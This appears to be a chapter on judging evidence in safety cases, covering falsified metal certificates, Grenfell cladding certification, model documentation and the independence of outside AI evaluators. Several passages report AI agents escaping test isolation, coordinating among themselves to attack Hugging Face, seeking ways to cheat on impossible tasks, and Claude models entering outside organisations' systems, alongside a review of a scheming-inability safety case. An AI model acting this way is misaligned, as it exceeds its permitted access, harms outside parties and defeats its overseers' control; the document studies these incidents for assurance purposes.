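A certificate of conformity is the issuer's assertion that a product meets a named specification, and the evidence behind it varies considerably. For metals, the European standard EN 10204 defines several types of document. In a type 2.1 declaration, the maker states that the goods comply with the order but gives no test results. In a type 3.1 certificate, the maker gives test results for the goods supplied, and an inspector from outside the production department confirms them. A type 3.2 certificate also needs confirmation from the buyer's inspector or an official inspector.

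IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, requires suppliers to provide a safety manual for any component they claim complies with it. The manual describes what the component does, how it can fail and how often, and the conditions under which these figures hold. Suppose a pressure sensor develops undetected dangerous faults at a rate λ of 2 per 10 million hours, and the supplier assumes that the buyer will test it every year. The average chance that the sensor has failed when somebody needs it is roughly λT/2, where T is the time between tests. Yearly testing gives about 0.0009, which falls within the second-strictest of the standard's four bands. If the buyer tests every three years, the figure is about 0.0026, and the sensor drops to the next band down. A safety case that cites the sensor's certificate is therefore incomplete unless it also shows how often the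 buyer tests the sensor.

A firm that makes chips for cars often doesn't know which car they will go into. ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, lets the firm develop a chip as a "safety element out of context". The firm writes down its assumptions about the vehicle and designs the chip to suit them. It might assume, for example, that another part will cut the power within 50 milliseconds of a fault signal. The carmaker then has to check each assumption against the real vehicle. If the power takes 200 milliseconds to cut, the car may be unsafe even though the chipmaker did everything it promised. The developer of a general-purpose language model is in much the same position, but its assumptions about use are seldom as precise.

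A supplier can also argue that a component is "proven in use". Both standards accept such arguments if the earlier use resembles the new one, the supplier accounts for any changes to the component, and there is a sound record of failures. If failures occur at a constant rate, T hours without one support a claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 3/T. For a million hours, that limit is about 3 failures per million hours. If customers report only one failure in ten, a million hours without a report supports a limit of only about 30 per million. A buyer should therefore ask how customers report failures before relying on the hours.

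Software can also have a record of origin, called a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a program. In 2021 an American government agency published the minimum contents of an SBOM, which include each component's supplier, name, version and dependencies on other components. When somebody finds a flaw in a widely used component, the buyer can quickly check whether its own software contains that component. An SBOM contains no claim that any component is safe, and a reader can't see what the supplier left out.

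SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording which source code, build service and settings were used to build a program. Its first build level requires only that a record exists. The second requires a hosted build service to generate and sign the record, and the third also requires the service to stop people who run a build from forging it. In a related framework, in-toto, a project's owner signs a plan of the permitted steps and the people allowed to carry them out. Each person signs a record of the files that went into and came out of their step. The buyer's software can then check that the records fit the plan and that no file changed between steps.

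### What a valid signature proves

When someone signs a document digitally, their software computes a short fingerprint of it, called a hash, and uses a secret key to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if even one character of the document has changed. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key signed exactly this text.

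If the hospital also has good reason to think that only the supplier holds the key, it knows who made the assertion. That answers Walton's question of whether the source really asserted the claim. It doesn't answer the questions about access and honesty, because a supplier can sign a false test result as easily as a true one.

A buyer can also check some software by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing hashes. But no hospital can retrain a large language model to check whether the supplier described the training correctly.

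### The Sapa Profiles certificates

Sapa Profiles, an aluminium manufacturer in Oregon, supplied extrusions (metal shaped by pushing it through a die) to hundreds of customers. Its parent company admitted, in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice (2019), that employees had falsified test results from at least 1996 to 2015. The tests involved slowly pulling a small sample apart to measure how much force the metal could take and how far it stretched.

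At one plant, staff sent each sample to the company's main laboratory with a form. A technician wrote the results on the form and faxed it back. The plant manager was supposed to compare them with the specification, but the manager and others altered failing figures, for example by changing a 1 to a 7. An assistant then typed the results onto a certificate, an employee signed it, and it went to the customer with the metal. The manager was colour-blind and sometimes made changes in a different colour of ink, but customers saw only the typed certificate. About 2,019 false results reached customers in this way.

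Staff at the plant also falsified reports from outside laboratories. In spring 2002, they told a government contractor that metal for its order had failed for a second time. They made a new batch and sent four samples to an outside laboratory, and all four failed. Somebody changed a 5 to an 8 on one of the laboratory's forms and whited out another failing result, and the plant certified the metal. Some of it went to the Missile Defense Agency. Because the plant had reported the earlier failures, the contractor probably found the final pass more believable.

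Dennis Balius, the supervisor of the main laboratory, led a second scheme from about 2002. He told technicians to "bump" failing results in the computer system. He also had them run the testing machine faster than the standard allowed and slow it down before customers or auditors visited. When an employee reported the handwritten changes, a quality manager replied that new software would soon make them impossible. Balius and his technicians then altered at least 4,126 results, mostly in that software.

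NASA later concluded that faulty Sapa metal had caused two launches of the Taurus XL rocket to fail. In 2009 and 2011, the shell around the satellite did not separate on command, and NASA lost the Orbiting Carbon Observatory and the Glory satellite, at a cost of more than $700 million. The company has admitted the falsification but disputes that its metal caused the failures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Company Agrees to $46 Million Penalty for Falsifying Test Results*, the settlement did not determine liability for them.

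Asking Sapa whether it was honest would have produced another assurance. For the metal that the outside laboratory tested, the contractor needed to check whether the laboratory had really made the claim attributed to it. The laboratory had reported failures, which the contractor could have discovered by getting the report directly from the laboratory. For tests in Sapa's own laboratory, the contractor needed to ask for backup evidence and insist on the original forms. After NASA's inspector general issued a subpoena in 2013, Sapa first produced black-and-white scans, which did not clearly show the alterations. Investigators found the different inks after they asked for the originals in 2014.

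Changes made in a computer system leave no handwritten marks. If the testing machine had digitally signed each result as it took the measurement, anyone who later edited a figure would have broken the signature. If the company had signed only the finished certificates, the signatures would have been valid even though the figures were false. Neither kind of signature would have exposed a badly cut sample or a machine running too fast. To catch those, a customer had to test the delivered metal. NASA had extrusions from a 2007 order tested, and they failed, although Sapa's certificate for them recorded a pass.

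### The Grenfell Tower certificates

The manufacturer of the cladding on Grenfell Tower could choose which results to pass on, so it did not need to change any figures. A fire in the tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people in June 2017. The public inquiry found that the cladding panels were the principal reason the flames spread so fast. Each panel, sold as Reynobond 55 PE, was a sheet of polyethylene between two thin sheets of aluminium. Builders could rivet the panels flat onto a frame or have them folded into "cassettes" that hang on rails.

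The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes what the manufacturer, Arconic, knew about the two forms. The French testing organisation CSTB tested both in December 2004. The riveted panels were rated B under the European classification, although Claude Wehrle, who worked in Arconic's technical sales support, later wrote that the company had passed by "arranging" the system. CSTB stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were giving off too much heat.

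Arconic then applied for a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, or BBA, a certification body whose approval it needed to sell to British housing projects. Its contract obliged Arconic to hand over any test data. Wehrle sent the riveted result, described it as "the fire reaction certificate for our product", and withheld the cassette result. He also proposed wording for the certificate, and the BBA accepted it. In January 2008 the BBA issued a certificate that covered both forms without distinguishing between them.

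The BBA was in no position to know how cassettes burned, although it had no motive to hide the facts and a buyer would naturally have treated it as an independent source. It had no fire test of cassettes, employed nobody with expertise in how materials react to fire, and depended for its data on Arconic, which had access to the facts and a motive to hide them.

So several people could have exposed the fault by asking Walton's first question. The BBA's project manager could have asked for a fire test of the cassettes in 2007, especially since CSTB had expressly limited its classification to riveted panels. Harley, the cladding contractor at Grenfell, could have asked for a test of the form it would install. The certificate itself also gave grounds for doubt. The BBA based its statement that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface" (a British fire rating) on tests of a fire-retardant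 version. It also warned that panels in other colours might perform differently, and it had no tests for either of the colours chosen for the tower.

The 2008 certificate became less accurate over time. CSTB classified the cassettes as E in 2011, and by January 2014 Arconic had decided to classify both forms as E. Wehrle told the sales staff about the decision in February. In April, the British sales representative sent Harley the certificate without comment.

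Meanwhile, the BBA was reviewing the certificate. Its staff wrote to Arconic at least twelve times, asking among other things for written confirmation that nothing had happened to invalidate it, which Arconic never gave. In January 2015, the BBA completed the review using Arconic's website, datasheets and brochures. The BBA had asked for backup evidence and received none. In Carneades, that would have defeated the argument, but the BBA left the certificate in force. It could have suspended the certificate, but that was not its practice when a manufacturer failed to reply.

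Arconic's conduct also shows a gap in Walton's lists, neither of which includes the question "What else do you know that bears on this?" A manufacturer can answer every question about the test it has disclosed and still mislead the buyer by withholding a bad result from another test. If the buyer asks for a signed statement of every fire test the manufacturer has run, with the results, the manufacturer must disclose the bad result, lie in writing or refuse to sign.

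Another manufacturer, Celotex, made insulation for the tower and used a certificate to lend authority to its claims about the product. Local Authority Building Control, a body representing council building inspectors, issued the certificate. Inside Housing reports that Celotex's Mr Roper accepted that a claim people might have dismissed as sales talk had been deliberately and dishonestly put into an official-looking document. Celotex gave the certificate to Harley, and the officer who approved the building work had looked at it. Celotex had also manipulated a fire test run by the Building Research Establishment. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* says the Establishment's weak procedures and record-keeping exposed it to such manipulation.

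Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that the manufacturers' dishonesty was "one very significant reason" why the tower had combustible cladding. This dishonesty doesn't excuse the certifiers, because buyers rely on certifiers largely in case a manufacturer isn't candid.

### Language models as purchased components

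The usual supplier document for a language model is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed the format. It called for developers to state the intended uses, describe the evaluation data and break the results down by group, so that a good average couldn't hide poor performance for some people. Such a card would have preserved the figure of 6 per cent for kidney patients. The largest developers now publish much longer documents, often called system cards, but a hospital may find nothing in them about drug doses.

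Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to supply documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. The documentation must give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, architecture, number of parameters, input and output formats, and licence. Where applicable, providers must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how they selected it.

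Test results are not on this list. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must document their evaluations and results, but that documentation is for the regulators. A builder could argue that understanding a model's limitations requires some results. Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice also promise to answer builders' requests for further necessary information, normally within 14 days. The hospital should make such a request, because a supplier could fill in every item in Annex XII without disclosing the 12 dangerous answers. Most providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk, and providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

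Studies of what developers publish suggest that buyers will often have to ask for information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers out of 100 on how much they disclosed. The average was low, at 40. It had been 58 in 2024, but both the questions and the set of companies had changed, so the drop doesn't prove that individual developers became more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Developers were especially secretive about training data. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) covered 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them.

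These indexes measure whether a developer has disclosed something, not whether it is true. Sapa's certificates would have scored well on completeness.

The hospital can check some things alone. If it runs a downloaded copy of the model, it can compare the file's hash with the one the supplier published. If it uses the model through the supplier's servers, it can ask the model the same few hundred questions every week and investigate when the answers change. It can also write its own dosing questions, including many about kidney failure, and have its pharmacists mark the answers. But it can't find out what the supplier trained the model on, or how many tests the supplier ran before choosing one to report. It also can't tell whether the supplier's test questions were in the training data. If they were, a good score may show only that the model had memorised the answers.

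### Sample testing, audit rights and liability

A NASA launch director said that the agency can't retest every component, but a buyer can catch a supplier whose certificates are often false by testing a random sample of deliveries. If 2 per cent of deliveries fail the specification despite their certificates, testing 100 gives an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.98^100). Testing ten gives only an 18 per cent chance. The buyer should choose the samples from delivered goods and get the results straight from the laboratory, because the supplier's staff could otherwise alter the results, as Sapa's did.

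Sampling is much weaker as evidence that a rare fault is rare. If the hospital's pharmacists mark 300 answers and find none dangerous, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 1 per cent. To support a rate of 2 in 10,000, they would have to mark about 15,000 answers and find none dangerous. The hospital would still need evidence from the supplier, or from a body that tests whole systems.

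An audit right lets the buyer inspect the supplier's records and premises. It is of little use if the supplier knows when the auditor is coming. Balius's technicians, for example, slowed their machine down for visitors. The contract should allow unannounced visits, access to original records and private conversations with staff. In July 2014, a Sapa technician emailed the plant manager about daily instructions to fake tests and offered to show him. The plant manager passed the complaint to the quality assurance manager, who ran the department it concerned. A customer's auditor who had spoken to that technician alone might have ended the scheme a year earlier.

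Liability gives a supplier a reason to be truthful even when nobody is checking. Sapa and its parent agreed to pay $46 million, and the company's profit on the falsified orders was about $1.8 million. At those figures, even a 4 per cent chance of being caught should have deterred a company that cared only about money. But the plant manager and Balius received bonuses tied partly to production, and for most of the 19 years they had little reason to expect to be caught. Balius received a three-year prison sentence, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, but only years after both satellites had been lost.

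The European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information. The hospital can't impose such fines, so it has to rely mainly on its contract. In a contract, "our testing was adequate" is a poor assurance because a court would struggle to decide whether it was false. The hospital should ask the supplier to warrant that it tested a named version on 2,000 questions, that the attached log is complete, and that it has disclosed every other dosing test it has run. It should also require the supplier to report any later result that contradicts these statements. If the supplier refuses and offers no other evidence, the hospital should give its statement no weight in the safety case.

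## Reports by outside evaluators

The hospital's third item of evidence is a report by an outside evaluator, an organization other than the developer that tests a system or reviews its safety case. The evaluator can offer expertise without the supplier's stake in the sale, but it usually sees only what the supplier has agreed to show. An argument from its report uses both of Walton's schemes, because the hospital trusts the evaluator as an expert on whether an answer would harm a patient and as a source in a position to know what happened in the tests. The evaluator's contract with the developer largely determines how much it is in a position to know.

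### What the contract decides

The developer usually chooses the evaluator and often chooses what they evaluate. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes its outside assessments as open-ended, with teams applying their own methods to a particular capability. Such an assessment supports claims only about the capability it covers, so even a well-done report on hacking ability doesn't support a claim about drug doses.

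Outside evaluators may test a different version of the model from the one released. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said that outside testers of its model o3 received early checkpoints (versions saved during development) as well as the final launch candidates. Testing an early checkpoint gives the developer time to fix what the testers find. But a report on that checkpoint supports a claim about the released model only if someone can show that later training changed nothing relevant.

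The length of an evaluation matters most when the evaluator finds nothing. Suppose a team has a 10 per cent chance of finding a given fault on each day of work. Its chance of finding the fault is 27 per cent in three days (1 − 0.9^3) and 96 per cent in thirty. "We found no serious fault" is therefore weak evidence after three days and fairly strong evidence after thirty, so a safety case should give the number of days next to the finding.

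The contract also determines who controls publication. Companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public information could appear in the public report. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI wants time to fix the problems an assessor finds before the assessor publishes them. Such a delay is reasonable for a security hole that attackers could use, provided the contract sets a deadline.

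Letting a developer veto an outside evaluator's report does more damage than letting it delay the report. If ten evaluators examine a model and the developer blocks the four reports of serious trouble, the public sees only the six favourable ones, all of which may be accurate. A hospital that relies on a published report should therefore ask whether the developer could have blocked it.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

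*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) shows that a team with almost no access can still find a lot. It reviews a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind claims that the model is unable to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). It argues first that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of its own circumstances) and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and second, on the basis of tests, that the model lacks at least one of these.

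Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months. Between them they knew system safety, AI governance, machine learning and model testing, though some had never worked on a safety case. They relied on published documents. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

After some background reading, each reviewer read the safety case independently and wrote down doubts, so that nobody could adopt a colleague's first impression. The team then examined the scope of the case, modelled the system it was meant to cover and listed its own routes to severe harm. Two members each took one branch of the argument, looked for defeaters in every element and criticised each other's work. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.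 The reviewers set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, an approach they took from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to counter confirmation bias in the people who write a safety case.

Having the reviewers read alone first was worth the effort. When they pooled their notes, they already had many of the doubts that the later analysis developed, and the members with more experience of AI and safety assurance had spotted more of them.

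Many of the gaps were in definitions. DeepMind did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold of over $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. "Internal deployment" might have meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers also could not tell whether the claim covered the model alone or also the tools around it, or whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a deployment decision.

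The reviewers also found gaps in the evidence. DeepMind labelled the support for one premise "expert consensus" and cited two sources, but the reviewers found that these supported only a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. The reviewers were asking Walton's opinion question (what did the expert actually assert?), and they needed no special access to ask it. DeepMind labelled the support for another premise, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy.

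They answered that premise with examples of their own. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both cases show that ordinary oversight can let one very harmful change through, but because they were accidents, they don't show that a saboteur could do the same and stay hidden.

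The reviewers judged the test results to be moderate evidence that the model did badly on the tested tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use.

Barrett and colleagues found gaps in a published argument, but those gaps do not show that Gemini is dangerous. They could not tell whether DeepMind lacked certain documents, such as a hazard log, or had kept them private. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. Instead, they spent much of their time reconstructing it.

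Bloomfield helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method the team applied, so a reader may give less weight to the team's complaints that DeepMind's diagram broke the rules of a related notation. The finding that DeepMind's paper does not define severe harm deserves more weight, because anyone can check the paper.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents. About 1,200 of them, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what the three investigators learned about the agents during six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and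 Ajeya Cotra work for METR and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI chose the dates, from 26 June to 13 July.

| What the investigators could see | What they could not see |
|---|---|
| Over 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board | A small share of messages that the agents sent by other routes |
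| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with their written reasoning | OpenAI's data systems, except for the datasets it supplied |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5 per cent of the attacking agents | The research model that made up the other 95 per cent, which OpenAI had shut down |
| Nine OpenAI researchers, who answered questions | OpenAI's own report before publication |

OpenAI first invited the team for two days and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. That selection could easily have over-represented the agents that attacked. After the investigators pointed out that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and added 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had chosen these with a simple search for any agent that used the message board. To test the new set, the investigators took 100 random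 messages and checked whether their dataset included the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity.

Without this check, the reader would have only OpenAI's word that the dataset was nearly complete. The reader must still rely on OpenAI's attestation that it had not redacted the transcripts, because the investigators could say only that they noticed no sign of redaction.

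Because their visits were short, the investigators didn't learn until the third one that "PHASEONE", a term used all over the message board, was an agent's name and not a stage of some project. There was also far too much text for them to read, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had joined the attack. They warn that these copies made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying.

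OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. In return, the investigators could state whether the cuts mattered. They declare at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers can't check this, but the investigators saw the missing text and would risk their reputation by making a false declaration.

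The report is good evidence of how the agents behaved during those weeks in July. It does not support a claim that OpenAI has fixed the cause or that the incident was isolated, because both questions were out of scope. METR had earlier proposed fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to training, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these could take weeks or months. If OpenAI's next safety case cites "an independent investigation by METR" under a goal about its new safeguards, a reviewer should strike out the citation.

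### Payment and goodwill

METR took no fee for the work, but its team used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the investigation. Although nobody at METR profited personally, the investigators could not have studied so much text so quickly without OpenAI's help. An evaluator that needs the same help next year has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They say these considerations affected some of their judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can reasonably accept the facts in the report and be more cautious about its tone, including its praise for OpenAI's openness.

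The clearest evidence of how far such pressures can distort a report comes from environmental auditing, where researchers checked auditors' measurements independently. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to submit environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. About half of the 473 plants in the experiment kept this system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

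Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. Duflo and colleagues found that the true figure was 59 per cent, and that many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants then cut their emissions, presumably because they could no longer buy a clean report.

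The experiment changed several things at once, so its results can't separate the effect of random assignment from that of the repeat measurements. They also don't apply directly to AI. A Gujarati auditor who reported honestly risked losing a client, whereas a nonprofit evaluator that takes no fee risks losing access, and its reports are public enough for rivals to criticise. The distortion is probably smaller in AI evaluation, but nobody has measured it. Random assignment would be difficult with so few competent evaluators. A central fund seems feasible, as do repeat measurements if developers give a second team access.

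Some AI evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator, meaning one that works inside the company, and pays it directly for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own criteria, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's business, so it may meet these criteria, but it would still prefer to keep that business, which is the same pressure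 the Gujarat auditors were under.

People also move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni worked at the evaluator Apollo Research before he joined OpenAI. Such moves spread skill, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at the developer has a personal incentive to be lenient. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's protocols for embedded assessors cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". Such periods normally bar people from assessing a company for some time after working there, but moves from evaluator to developer need a rule as well.

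In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Balesni and two colleagues. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Balesni and one of the others, Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Everyone quoted has a stake in the dispute, but such fear would weaken evaluators' reports even if OpenAI's reasons were sound, because staff are the people most likely to tell an evaluator what is missing from the documents.

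### Careless testing

An honest, independent evaluator can still do sloppy work. One of Walton's sub-questions is whether an expert is conscientious, and events in 2026 gave reviewers good reason to ask it. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the open internet from cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be sealed off, and had then entered outside organisations' real systems. Developers attributed incidents like these to misconfigured evaluations. Some of the evaluations involved were run by the security company Irregular, which appears in OpenAI's 2025 survey answers under its earlier name, Pattern Labs.

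The damage to outsiders was the most serious result, but the faults also make the test reports less reliable. If a model has internet access that the testers don't know about, it may download a solution, and its score will then overstate what it can work out alone. It may also spend time trying to reach the outside world instead of working on the task, which would lower its score. A reader who has only the score can't tell whether either happened.

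It also suits a developer to call a test environment "misconfigured", because this blames the environment, which an outside firm may have built, and draws attention away from a model that continued into someone else's computers. The outside firm has an interest in blaming the model instead. According to Tom's Guide, METR is investigating Anthropic's incidents, which is better than relying on either party's explanation.

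ExploitGym had a less obvious defect. Its creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into by the method the instructions require. An agent that solved every solvable task without cheating would therefore score only 60 to 70 per cent, and someone who didn't know this might underestimate the agent. Wijk and colleagues found that agents given impossible tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat.

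The investigators also disclosed their mistakes. One of their AI assistants left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and they did not notice for some time. This admission is mildly reassuring, since every large evaluation contains errors and a team that reports none probably didn't look for them. The hospital could ask its evaluator for proof that someone tried to reach the internet from inside the test environment before the tests began. It could also have a second pharmacist re-mark fifty of the answers without seeing the first marks. An evaluator's name and signature do not establish any of this. A 2009 review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft had already shown as much when it criticised the independent adviser on the aircraft's safety case.

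### Working inside the developer

Many evaluators now want to work inside AI companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version of a model is not enough. Some of the worst risks may arise while the developer uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures and monitoring around a model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

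Apollo Research was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had something to gain. But the Hugging Face attack strongly supports its first point. Most of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend for production, and an evaluator who received only launch candidates would never have seen it.

Embedded evaluators work under very different terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes the most generous arrangement so far. The researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, and METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's permission to publish.

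In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit takes no payment, although OpenAI supplies computing power and equipment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

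| Arrangement | What the evaluators get | What the developer can keep out of the public report |
|---|---|---|
| Review of DeepMind's safety case | Published documents and one clarification | Nothing |
| METR's Hugging Face investigation | Six days on site, selected datasets, interviews | Any non-public information |
| Transluce's pilot at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
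| METR's work at Anthropic | Nearly the access of an internal risk team | Customer data, legally privileged information, details of model architecture |

Under the terms in the third row, Transluce could not have published its results on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but a regulator or a hospital reading the public report would learn nothing about such a model.

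Critics have focused on who controls assessors' access to people at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo Research's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and can use an existing process to get official statements about things they learned informally. An official statement is easier to cite than an informal remark, but it replaces an employee's testimony with the company's, and a nervous employee may prefer to say nothing.

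Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation is not independent if the company has the final say over much of what is investigated. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it may also be biased, but the terms it quotes are public. OpenAI stresses the range of material it offers. It lists model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Both descriptions can be accurate, since an assessor may receive a great deal of material and still have no say in which material it receives.

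Even with perfect access, evaluators might not be independent. Those who share an office with the people they assess may come to see problems as those people do, and they could lose their place there. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place in large banks. Unlike banks, though, AI companies let evaluators in voluntarily and can ask them to leave. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell uses the same comparison to argue that six people are far too few. He expects them to find real problems in the areas they reach but leave other areas unreviewed.

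Inside access still seems worth having, because an outsider, however independent, would not have seen the agents' message board. But embedded evaluators are poor judges of their own independence, so a developer should also give its safety case to people who want nothing from it. The DeepMind reviewers did not need inside access to notice that nobody had defined "severe harm".

### Pledges, codes and laws

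Most of this access depends on promises. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Anthropic began giving METR that access in October. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's November programme and thinks its four assessors are well chosen, but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

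Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed that voluntary accord on 29 September. As quoted by CNBC, it calls on companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could do this under any arrangement in the table above, or under one that let it suppress the entire report.

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI promise to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. The two main exceptions are when a company can show that the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, and when it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is understandable in such a small field, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow.

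A legislature can turn a developer's promise to be audited into a legal duty, as legislators in Illinois set out to do with Senate Bill 315. This prevents the developer from cancelling the audit after a bad year, but it doesn't guarantee that the audit will be honest. Plants in Gujarat were legally required to have their emissions audited, yet the auditors they chose and paid still passed most of the plants that broke the particulate limit.

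## Competence requirements for assessors and auditors

An evaluator can be fully independent and still lack the skill to find a fault. Suppose the hospital has finished its safety case and wants to hire an assessor, a person or body that judges whether a safety case or system meets a standard. Two consultants apply, and each warns the hospital's board against the other. Nobody on the board has assessed a language model, so the board must choose between two experts whose work it can't check.

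### How a novice can judge an expert

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses five kinds of evidence that someone in the board's position might use:

- the arguments each expert gives, and how well she answers her rival's
- how many other experts agree with her
- appraisals of her expertise by people qualified to judge it
- her interests and biases
- her track record

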